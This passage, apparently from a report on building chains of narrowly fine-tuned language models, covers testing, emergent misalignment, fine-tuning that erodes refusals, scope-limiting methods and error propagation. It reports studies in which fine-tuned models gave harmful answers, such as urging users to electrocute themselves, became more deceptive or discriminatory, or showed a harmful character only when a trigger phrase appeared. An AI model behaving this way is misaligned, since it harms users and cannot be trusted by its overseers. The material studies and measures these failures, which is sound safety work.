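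Accidental patterns are easier to spot in a small dataset. Someone who reads ten sentences may notice that every enquiry ends in a question mark, and adding one complaint such as "Why did you charge me twice?" is enough to rule out the punctuation rule. Noticing every such pattern in forty full letters is much harder, and some patterns may involve features that people don't think to look for.

The model's earlier training makes it more likely to learn some rules than others, usually sensible ones, but that training also involves chance. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), researchers fine-tuned versions of a 410-million-parameter model whose original training had differed only in its random seed. Each version learned facts about invented people, cities and countries, and then had to combine two facts to answer a new kind of question. Some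 versions got 30% of these questions right and others 54%, although the fine-tuning data was the same, so nobody could have predicted the difference by reading that data.

Mosbach and colleagues found a similar gap on inputs that resembled the training data. Among 450 BERT models trained on one task with various seeds and settings, some fitted the training examples equally well but differed noticeably in accuracy on other examples.

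### How much a small test can show

A developer can find out how a trained model behaves by testing it, but a small test leaves a lot of doubt. If a model fails on a share p of all letters, the chance that it handles n randomly chosen letters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

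p ≈ 3/n.

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could therefore still fail on about 1% of letters. To show that it fails on fewer than one letter in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

One of Chavan's models produced valid output on all 14 tasks without constrained decoding. If those tasks had been a random sample of real ones, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 19%. Constrained decoding gives the developer a better reason than 14 successes to expect valid output, because the program removes every invalid token, but there is no such guarantee that the contents will be correct.

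The bound also applies only to letters like those in the test. If only 15 of the 300 letters open with a greeting, the failure rate for such letters could be as high as 18%. The bound is specific to the tested weights as well. If the company adds a few examples and retrains the classifier, the new version may make different mistakes, so it needs a new test.

### A narrow task with plenty of data

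The evidence favours a narrow task over a small dataset as a way to make a model predictable. A narrow task limits the possible outputs, lets a program enforce their format, and makes it practical to test most kinds of input the model will receive. A developer who adds more examples keeps these advantages and mainly loses the ability to read the whole dataset.

More data can also reduce valid but wrong orders, the errors that matter most. With the word format, increasing the pool of pizza orders from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the smaller model's share of these errors from 14.7% to 10.1% and raised its accuracy from 73.3% to 79.2%. The larger model improved less, and neither model gained much from millions more orders. The extra orders came from the same program as the first 10,000, so they may have added little variety.

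Celikik and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model on a narrow task, but they used about 187,000 groups of annotations. The model chose from only 34 grammatical concepts and marked each use as correct or incorrect. In a sample of ordinary lessons, it found 85.2% of the correct annotations, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general model that they only prompted, found 76.0%.

They also kept the benefit of human reading by using it for the test data, where two people independently annotated each of 3,666 sentences and a third settled their disagreements. The telephone company could do the same on a smaller scale by training on as many varied letters as it can get and having its clerks carefully check a few hundred others for testing. The clerks would then have a much better idea of what the model does, even though they knew much less about its training data.

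## What does a narrowly trained model do outside its subtask?

A language model fine-tuned for one subtask usually keeps most of its base model's other abilities, but the training can change how it uses them. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples sometimes makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and even ordinary examples can make it more willing to help with dangerous requests. The surest protection is to limit what a stage can output, but this works only for stages with a small set of possible answers.

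### Narrow training, broad abilities

Training a model to sort letters rewards it for labelling them correctly, but not for forgetting how to write a poem or explain how to pick a lock. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models with LoRA on thirteen narrow datasets, then retested them on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. Averaged over the datasets, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores, and the other two lost about six or seven.

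The telephone company's classifier may therefore do much more than the narrow task it was trained for. This hardly matters while it receives ordinary letters, but it can matter when a customer pastes in a page of instructions or an earlier stage passes on malformed input. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) mentions shopping assistants that give customers programming advice.

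### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on answers containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Domingues and colleagues list examples from GPT-4o, including answers that told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples.

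Nadaf (2026) describes the experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The dataset had 6,000 examples. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it was harmless and well-meaning) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. By this standard, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter coding model.

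Betley and colleagues also trained models on nearly identical insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the security holes alone can't explain it. It seems to depend on what the examples imply about the intentions of whoever wrote them.

This counts against the claim that small datasets make models predictable. Someone could read all 6,000 examples and correctly predict that the model would write insecure code, yet have no reason to expect it to give advice about electrocution.

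### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the base model already represents different kinds of speaker, and that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts it towards a bad one. Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after that of a careful one, so any difference in its internal vectors had to come from the description. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference separately for four subjects, including code. The directions from different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

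Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its internal vectors. If the columns of U are the directions, this replaces each vector h with

h − UUᵀh,

which leaves everything in h except the part that lies along those directions. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

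This is good evidence that the directions matter, at least in this model, but it isn't a ready-made fix. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Both results depend on the same judge's alignment ratings, so they aren't independent. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the finished weights failed. The original contrast also didn't reappear in this smaller model. Versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the security-class version gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

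Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can change a hidden variable, which they call character, that affects the model's answers on every subject. They trained two models on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. The training answers showed an evil character for one model and were simply incorrect for the other. Training on the evil answers produced strong misalignment but barely changed scores on general knowledge, while training on the incorrect answers lowered those scores and produced almost no misalignment.

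The comparison is somewhat uneven, because an openly malicious answer reveals much more about its writer than a mistaken one. Su and colleagues also counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Nadaf's models, also trained on bad advice, gave many more misaligned answers under a broader standard, so it's still unclear how far the effects of honest mistakes in a dataset can spread. Excessive agreement and confident fabrication, two other traits that Su and colleagues tested, may be more relevant to a company. Both carried over to new subjects more strongly than the evil character did.

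### Separating old harm from new

A fine-tuned model may give harmful answers because its base model already did, because the harm falls within the subject it trained on, or because the training spread to other subjects. Only the last is emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to separate them. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each fine-tuned model, they drop the items that match the subject of its training data and compare the rest with the base model's results. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

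(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

The shift is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a model that deceived on 60% of items before training and 80% afterwards has a shift of 0.5. The table shows each model's average shift over the thirteen datasets.

| Model (parameters) | All eight behaviours | Deception only |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (14 billion) | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.306 | 0.446 |
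| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma shifted as much as the 12-billion one, and the size of the shift had no clear relationship with model size across the eight models. The two newest models shifted least, which is encouraging, but for one of them, Qwen3.8, this may be due to an unusual design in which LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. Ministral's large shift may partly reflect a loss of ability, since its general scores fell noticeably, as did those of one other model. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

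The benchmark also shows that a short test can easily miss a problem. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which would matter a great deal in a stage that sorts customers' letters.

### What ordinary datasets do

The datasets in these experiments were flawed on purpose. The best available evidence suggests that training on letters with correctly completed extraction forms carries much less risk of emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues trained a second version of each model for twelve of their thirteen datasets, using the same prompts with good answers, and the shifts in those versions were close to zero.

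Training on data that looks harmless can still cause broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues also cite experiments in which this happened with individually innocent examples, such as facts that together imply a particular persona. Replies in which clerks routinely misled customers about refunds reveal more about the writer's character than a completed extraction form does, so the drafting stage's training data probably deserves the closest inspection.

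A more common problem is that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can undo a general model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model then answered and its score on MMLU, where guessing earns about 25%.

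| Training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

LoRA protected the model's refusals when the model was trained on 100 examples, but not when it was trained on 5,000. The effect also depends on the model, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only 9.1% of harmful requests after the same LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

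Fine-tuning seems to override the model's refusals rather than erase them. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's internal state from a safe version of the model into the fine-tuned version, they restored 96.9% of the model's original preference for refusing. After the model was trained on 100 ordinary examples, ten examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero.

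Alpaca is a broad dataset that trains a model to answer whatever it receives, so it may weaken refusals more than a narrow one would. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that training on Alpaca or a similar dataset weakened refusals in models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, even with LoRA. But when they trained the smaller model on its own answers to the same questions, its refusals weakened very little. This suggests that the new content or format of the examples caused the loss, rather than training itself.

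### Do short answers avoid the problem?

In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on narrow tasks with definite right answers, mostly true-or-false, multiple-choice and sentence-completion questions. They concluded that well-meaning users who fine-tune on such tasks are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, dispute this. They trained three models with LoRA on seven tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics, code and translation, and tried two learning rates (which control the size of each adjustment to the weights). The higher rate generally improved task results but weakened refusals much more. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the subtask would tend to choose the higher rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used a model with stronger refusals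 and gentler training.

Their results allow a rough comparison of training on short and long answers. At the higher rate, Llama 3 8B answered an average of 18% of harmful requests after training on the three multiple-choice tasks, and 22% after training on the four tasks with longer outputs. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the averages were 20% and 19%. Training on short answers therefore gave no consistent protection when the model could later write at length. *RefusalGuard*, a 2026 paper on preserving refusals, also reports that training on school mathematics substantially reduced refusals in models as small as 2 billion parameters, though less than training on harmful data did.

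These experiments measured refusals, which are only one part of how a model behaves outside its subtask. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on answers that contain only deliberately wrong labels can cause emergent misalignment.

Gentler training may also explain why the good-answer versions in EMERGE showed almost no shift. Domingues and colleagues used half the learning rate of Zhang and colleagues' lower setting and went through the data once.

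Adding refusals to the training data can help, but their quality matters. Zhang and colleagues mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples. Random examples from one public collection raised Llama 3's average rate of harmful answers from 20% to 59%, while random examples from another lowered it to 7.5%. Choosing refusals to requests the model would otherwise have answered lowered the rates to 13.7% and 4.3%, respectively. More refusals generally also meant more refusals of harmless requests.

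### Training a stage to decline

A more direct way to narrow a stage is to train it to reject everything outside its subtask. Yunis and colleagues compared several methods on models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The simplest is an instruction in the prompt. Another is ordinary fine-tuning in which the answer to every out-of-scope example is "I cannot answer that." Preference training teaches the model to favour the good response in a pair of good and bad responses to each input. A probe is a small separate classifier that uses the model's internal vectors to accept or reject the input.

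The most unusual method, circuit breakers, changes those vectors directly. If v is the model's internal representation of an input before training and v′ is the representation afterwards, the training reduces

‖v − v′‖² for in-scope inputs, and max(0, cos(v, v′)) for the rest.

The first term preserves how the model processes in-scope inputs. The second pushes other representations away from their original direction, so the output often breaks down into repeated text. A program can detect this, but a customer shouldn't see it.

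In one experiment, the in-scope tasks were six kinds of language work, such as summarising and judging sentiment. The out-of-scope training examples covered only mathematics and working out what a described function would return. The last column shows the results for kinds of request that never appeared in training.

| Method | In-scope inputs declined | Familiar out-of-scope inputs declined | Unfamiliar out-of-scope inputs declined |
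|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Ordinary fine-tuning appears to work very well until the model receives an unfamiliar request. It did much better in tests with more varied out-of-scope examples, and Yunis and colleagues recommend it when the examples are varied. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, so a clerk's time may be better spent varying the examples than adding more. Circuit breakers needed less variety but were hard to tune. The probe caught more unfamiliar requests than any other method, but it also turned away nearly a fifth of legitimate requests and performed poorly on smaller models.

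None of the methods came close to resisting every deliberate attempt to get around them. A model that has learned to decline other tasks still has the ability to do them. Training it to decline should help with misdirected letters and stray instructions, but a company shouldn't rely on this to stop someone determined to misuse the stage.

### Removing the other skills

A model without the unwanted abilities would be safer. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies several ways to make one. Pruning deletes parts of a general model that contribute little to the chosen task, and further training repairs the damage. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate a larger one on that task alone. A developer can also train a small model from scratch on narrow data.

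Some narrow skills may be hard to learn without broader training, which could limit the last approach. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a version of the parity puzzle with 16 hidden positions. When the training also included four smaller puzzles covering four positions each, 27 of 40 networks learned the full puzzle, compared with none of 40 trained on the full puzzle alone. They acknowledge that the task is artificial and that many real skills don't need this help.

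Making a Python specialist by pruning a 1-billion-parameter language model and retraining it took much less data than distillation or training from scratch. The model's skills were apparently spread across the network, and the method did not find a separate set of "Python neurons". After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important.

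That makes it difficult to delete one skill and keep another. In small networks trained on two groups of puzzles, Michaud and colleagues pruned everything they could while preserving the first group, and could often still recover some ability on the second. They had more success when they first retrained the network with an added penalty,

λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron),

where the outer sum covers all the neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the chosen task needs them. After this step, they could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

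The pruned language models were tested only on Python, so nobody knows whether they lost their other abilities or only became smaller. Pruning is a promising way to reduce the compute a stage needs, but there is little evidence so far that it makes the stage narrow.

### Limiting what can leave the stage

A classifier doesn't need to lose its other abilities if it has no way to use them in its output. With constrained decoding, the telephone company's classifier can output only one of its five labels, about 2.3 bits of information, so it couldn't explain how to make a weapon even if it no longer refused any request.

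But if training has made the model discriminate, it can still do so by choosing among the five permitted labels. The company also needs a label such as "none of these", because the program will otherwise force a job application or a page of stray instructions into one of the existing categories. The model has to learn when to use that label, and Yunis and colleagues' results suggest training it on many kinds of unsuitable input.

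A fixed output format protects an extraction stage only partially if the form includes a free-text field, and it gives almost no protection to a drafting stage, because that stage writes text for customers.

### What to test before using a stage

The amount of testing should therefore depend on how freely a stage can write. For a classifier with fixed labels, the company could send pairs of letters that differ only in the customer's name or dialect and check that the labels match. It should also try a few hundred unsuitable inputs of kinds not found in the training data, and count how many ordinary letters the stage wrongly rejects.

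The drafting stage needs a broader test, on subjects other than telephone bills. The company should give the same harmful requests to the base model and the fine-tuned one, because only the comparison can show what the training changed. It should score deception, discrimination and invented facts separately. It should also test more than one training run. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the same training recipe produced a model that fulfilled 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending only on the random seed.

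Some test requests should look like the company's own letters, with the layout and instructions that the stage receives in use. Su and colleagues trained models that behaved almost normally until a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and then showed the harmful character they had learned. A company can't try every phrase, but it can at least test the format it trained the model on. It should repeat these tests after any retraining, even if accuracy on the subtask hasn't changed.

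## How do errors pass from one stage to the next?

If a chain's stages fail independently and no stage repairs an earlier mistake, the chain's success rate is the product of the stages' success rates. Three stages that are each right 95% of the time would succeed together about 86% of the time. Real chains can do better, because later stages repair some mistakes and other mistakes do no harm. They can also do much worse, especially when a stage leaves out something that a later one needs.

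### The product rule

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that each stage produces a right output from a right input. Without repair, the chain succeeds only if all three stages do. If their failures are independent,

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

Helland and colleagues' debiasing chain has a classifier, an extractor and a rewriter. They published no scores for the separate stages, but if each were right 95% of the time, the chain would succeed on about 86% of sentences (0.95³). To reach 95% overall, each stage would have to be right about 98.3% of the time. A chain of ten stages at 95% each would succeed only about 60% of the time.

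The loop in that chain adds chances to fail. After each rewrite, the sentence goes back to the classifier, which should now answer "no bias". A sentence with one bias therefore needs four correct outputs in a row, which happens 81% of the time, and one with two biases needs seven, which happens 70% of the time.

Wrongly answering "no bias" is a worse mistake for the classifier than choosing the wrong type of bias, because it stops the loop. If the classifier chooses the wrong type, the sentence about the lead programmer and "his career" might go to the models for benevolent sexism, which have learned to find flattering stereotypes and may leave "his" alone. But the sentence then returns to the classifier, which has another chance to pick the right type.

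If every pass were a fresh attempt and failed passes did no damage, the chain would eventually correct a share of biased sentences equal to

0.857 / (0.857 + 0.03) ≈ 0.97.

The two numbers in the denominator are the chances that a pass ends in a correction or in a false "no bias". Any other result leads to another attempt. On these assumptions, the loop eventually repairs about 97% of misrouted sentences, and the rest fail because a pass returns a false "no bias".

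Helland and colleagues used a low temperature, so a model that receives the same sentence twice will probably make the same mistake twice. A misrouted sentence could keep circulating until it reaches a limit on the number of passes, or a specialist could damage it along the way.

### Errors that coincide

For stages this reliable, the product rule is close to the worst case. The rule assumes that stages fail independently, so three stages that are each 95% reliable would get 14.3% of letters wrong. That figure would be 15% if no two stages ever failed on the same letter, and 5% if all three always failed on the same letters.

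Rayner, Carter and colleagues, in *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, tested the product rule on a system from the early 1990s that translated spoken English into Swedish. They divided its work into four phases and ran 1,001 sentences through it. The phases had error rates of 21.2%, 15.9%, 10.3% and 21.8%. From these rates, the rule predicts that 53.5% of translations would fail, but 46.2% did.

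The stages tended to fail on the same sentences. When the speech recogniser had understood a sentence correctly, the grammatical analysis failed 10.5% of the time. When the recogniser had got it wrong, the analysis failed 36.3% of the time, even though the researchers had substituted a correct transcript. The gap was just as large for sentences of ten words or fewer, so long sentences don't explain it. Rayner and colleagues suggest that the components shared weak points because their developers had trained or adjusted them all on similar material.

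The telephone company's specialists would probably share weak points too, since they would all be trained on the same archive of letters. An unusual letter that the classifier gets wrong is likely to be hard for the drafting stage as well. Because of this overlap, the chain gets more letters right than the product rule predicts. It also means that testing one stage on all letters can be misleading, because in use an earlier stage has often already mishandled the hardest ones.

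Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that prompted models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in their context. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it received only its most recent turns, although this works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier mistakes no longer have this effect when models reason at length before answering. Passing a chain's whole history to every stage may therefore lead to more errors, at least with models that answer directly.

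### Errors that do no harm

The product rule also assumes that a wrong intermediate output always ruins the result. For two stages, a more general formula is

P(success) = p × a + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the chance that the first stage is right, a is the second stage's success rate after a right input, and r is its success rate after a wrong one. The product rule sets r to zero. It's higher than zero if the second stage can repair a mistake, or if the mistake doesn't matter. If the extraction stage gets a date wrong and the reply never mentions the date, the customer will not notice.

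In the pipeline behind *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, one kind of final judgement was wrong 31.4% of the time when the earlier steps were clean and 47.5% of the time when they were flawed. More than half of the judgements were therefore still right despite flawed inputs. Entries with flawed earlier steps accounted for only about 16% of the errors, and the final step produced the rest from clean inputs.

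Models differ a lot in how often they recover from an earlier error. *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) describes chains of two requests in which the second depends on the first. The weakest models almost never recovered from a wrong first answer. The best models did better mainly because they got the first answer right more often, and to a lesser extent because they recovered more often when it was wrong.

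### Three ways for trouble to reach the next stage

The most familiar kind of error propagation starts with a wrong output. For example, a customer complains about the March bill, the extraction stage records "May", and the drafting stage writes an apology for the May bill. A more accurate extraction stage would prevent this.

Even when no stage makes a mistake, an omission can do as much harm, as with the form that had no field for a death in the family. Every stage could score 100% on its own test, so the product rule would predict 100% for the chain. A more accurate extraction stage wouldn't help, and the company would have to change the form or give the drafting stage the letter.

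A stage can fail even when its input is correct and complete, if that input differs from its training data. Suppose the drafting stage was trained on forms that clerks had filled in, with dates such as "2 March 2026". When a letter is vague, the extraction stage correctly writes "early March", but the drafting stage's training data had no dates in that format. A mismatch of this kind may explain why IBM's answerability adapter did much worse with passages from an actual search than on its benchmark.

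Research on trained translation systems gives some idea of how strongly a later stage reacts to its input. *Integrated Training for Sequence-to-Sequence Models Using Non-Autoregressive Transformer* (2021) used one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. When the researchers made the English worse or better, the second model reduced the effect of both the errors and the improvements. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared designs for translating speech and found that a separate transcriber and translator run in sequence reacted more strongly to changes in the transcript than models whose parts were trained together.

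### Training on clean inputs

Researchers have studied the mismatch problem in detail in imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert. A model that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees few examples of a car heading for the kerb. When it makes a small mistake, it ends up in a position it hasn't trained on, where it is more likely to make another. In text generation, the same problem is called exposure bias. The model trains on correct earlier words but has to generate text from words it has written itself.

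Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast the mistakes can build up. Suppose a task has T steps and the model errs at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert meets. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, and every step from then on may also go wrong. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

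ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than T²ε, the bound that they give. It grows with the square of the number of steps.

They cite a sequence-prediction problem that comes close to this worst case. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, their formula gives an average of about 29 mistakes. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be one.

The bound is better if the model's error rate is ε in the situations that it creates itself. The extra cost is then at most

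uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert could soon recover, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can spoil everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns.

Quadratic growth matters much less for a short chain in which only the final reply counts. With three stages, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3ε, however badly later stages handle an earlier error. A more serious problem is that ε, as measured, may not apply within the chain. If the company measured the drafting stage's 5% error rate on forms from clerks, that rate may not hold for forms from the extraction stage, even correct ones. If it doesn't, neither the product rule nor the bound can predict how often the chain will fail.

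One remedy is forward training, in which the developer trains a separate model for each step, in order, using the real outputs of the models before it. Ross and colleagues consider this impractical for long tasks because it needs one model per step, but a chain of narrow models already has one per stage. The telephone company would train the classifier, run it on new letters, and train the extraction stage on those letters with the labels the classifier actually gave them. It would then run both stages on another set of new letters to produce the forms for training the drafting stage. Each set of letters should be new because a model is likely to make fewer errors on letters it was trained on.

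Someone still has to write the correct output for every flawed input, and sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information to do so. If a clerk writes a sympathetic reply because the letter mentions a death that the form leaves out, the drafting stage may learn to offer condolences at random. Forward training can help with a mismatch but can't restore missing information. The later stages may also need retraining whenever the company replaces an earlier one.

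Ross and colleagues' own method, DAgger, is for a single model that acts repeatedly. The developer runs the model, asks the expert what the model should have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the model. Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game, *Super Mario Bros.* and handwriting recognition. DAgger would suit the classifier in the debiasing loop, which has to judge sentences that other models have rewritten. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) provides guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses logarithmic loss, which language models normally train on.

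*Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning* (2017) provides some direct evidence that practice on imperfect inputs reduces error propagation. It studied programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure one decision at a time. The researchers corrected one wrong decision, ran the program again, and counted how many other mistakes disappeared. In programs trained by reinforcement learning, which exposed them to the results of their own mistakes, a smaller share of errors came from earlier ones.

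### What is lost at the interface

A prompted chain can lose much of its accuracy when its later stages can't see the original problem. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from GSM-Hard (school word problems rewritten to be harder) and 200 from MATH-500 (competition problems). They did not fine-tune any of the models.

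In Bu and colleagues' main chain, the first stage lists the quantities in the problem and states the question. Later stages write the arithmetic expressions, solve them and give the answer in a fixed format. In the strict version, each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. In the other version, it also receives the original problem (re-grounding). The versions are otherwise identical, including each stage's instructions and output limit. Bu and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition tax.

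The largest difference in the main tests was 40.5 percentage points, for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved by that model and the three newest models.

| Model | Previous output only | Original problem too | One request, no chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
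| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Gemma 3 can solve most of these problems in a single request, so its 15% score in the strict chain can't come from a lack of mathematical ability. Re-grounding recovered 63% of the gap between the strict chain and the single request. That was also the median recovery across the 322 tests where the single request led by more than five points.

The effect was common but not universal. In the main chain, 17 of 20 models did clearly better on MATH-500 with the original problem, and 16 of 20 did on GSM-Hard. Of the 118 main comparisons, 70 were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and 54 after a stricter correction.

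Re-grounding makes the input longer, and extra length might help by itself. To check this, Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem, or all but one, with blanks, keeping the layout and the number of words. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points on the three models they tried, so length alone didn't help. They ran this check only on GSM-Hard, not on MATH-500, where the largest loss occurred. Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three quarters recovered 15% to 40% of it. This isn't surprising, since a problem with half its words missing is usually impossible to solve.

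### Keeping the relationships

The loss depends heavily on what the first stage passes on. Given the problem "Anna has 12 stamps, three times as many as Ben. How many does Ben have?", a stage that lists only the quantities and the question could write "12; 3; how many does Ben have?" Every item is correct, but the next stage lacks the information needed to choose between multiplying and dividing.

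Bu and colleagues varied this instruction in a shorter, three-stage chain. One version asked for the quantities and the question, and another also asked for "every relationship stated between them". They tried each version as a list and as prose. The table shows how many points Gemma 3 12B lost on MATH-500 without the original problem.

| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
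| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

With a list, the added phrase reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. It also reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Prose did better than a list even when the instruction didn't mention relationships, perhaps because it's hard to restate a problem in sentences without saying how the numbers are connected.

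The telephone company's form is also a list. If it records three payments of £40, £40 and £25, the drafting stage also needs information on which is the duplicate and which is an earlier refund. But a program can check a list of fields much more easily than prose, so the company would do better to keep the form and add a field showing how the payments are related.

### Where to show the original again

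Bu and colleagues also tested which stage should receive the original problem if only one can. They built a chain in which the first stage restated the problem fully and the second reduced it to a list, losing information. Giving the original to the third stage worked better than giving it to the second on all seven models and both sets of problems, even though every later stage depends on the second.

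Re-grounding every stage raised Gemma 3 12B's score on MATH-500 by 25.0 points. Re-grounding only the third stage raised it by 23.5 points, while re-grounding only the second lowered it by 2.5. The second stage could then read the whole problem, but its instructions still required it to pass on a short list. Re-grounding only the second stage lowered the MATH-500 scores of all seven models, by 0.5 to 7.0 points, but lowered the GSM-Hard scores of only three.

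When the first stage made the list instead, the next two stages both came after the loss, and re-grounding either one helped about equally.

It is harder to predict which stage will suffer most. Bu and colleagues expected a stage to suffer if it could output only an expression, but not if it could reason step by step. They recorded this prediction before testing it on new chains, and it was wrong. On GSM-Hard, Gemma 3 12B gained 46 points when the stage that could reason received the original problem, and 9 points when the expression-only stage received it. A developer therefore has to try giving the original problem to each stage in turn.

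### How far the result applies

The strict chain is an extreme design because each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output, whereas many chains pass on more. Bu and colleagues didn't separate the effect of removing the original problem from the effect of removing the earlier outputs. They also didn't test the strict chain with the same number of extra tokens to use for something else, such as a second attempt.

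The loss may be smaller outside mathematics. Bu and colleagues could make only four clean comparisons, with two models on a puzzle about the last letters of words, and the loss was smaller in all four. With one chain, for example, Qwen2.5-7B lost 27 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on the puzzle. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which a model answered subquestions either in one context or in separate ones. Average accuracy on four sets of questions was 85.6% in one context and 81.8% in separate ones. A loss of about four points may be a better guide than a loss of forty for a chain that replies to letters, although that experiment changed both the number of requests and their contents.

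### Chains that repair mistakes

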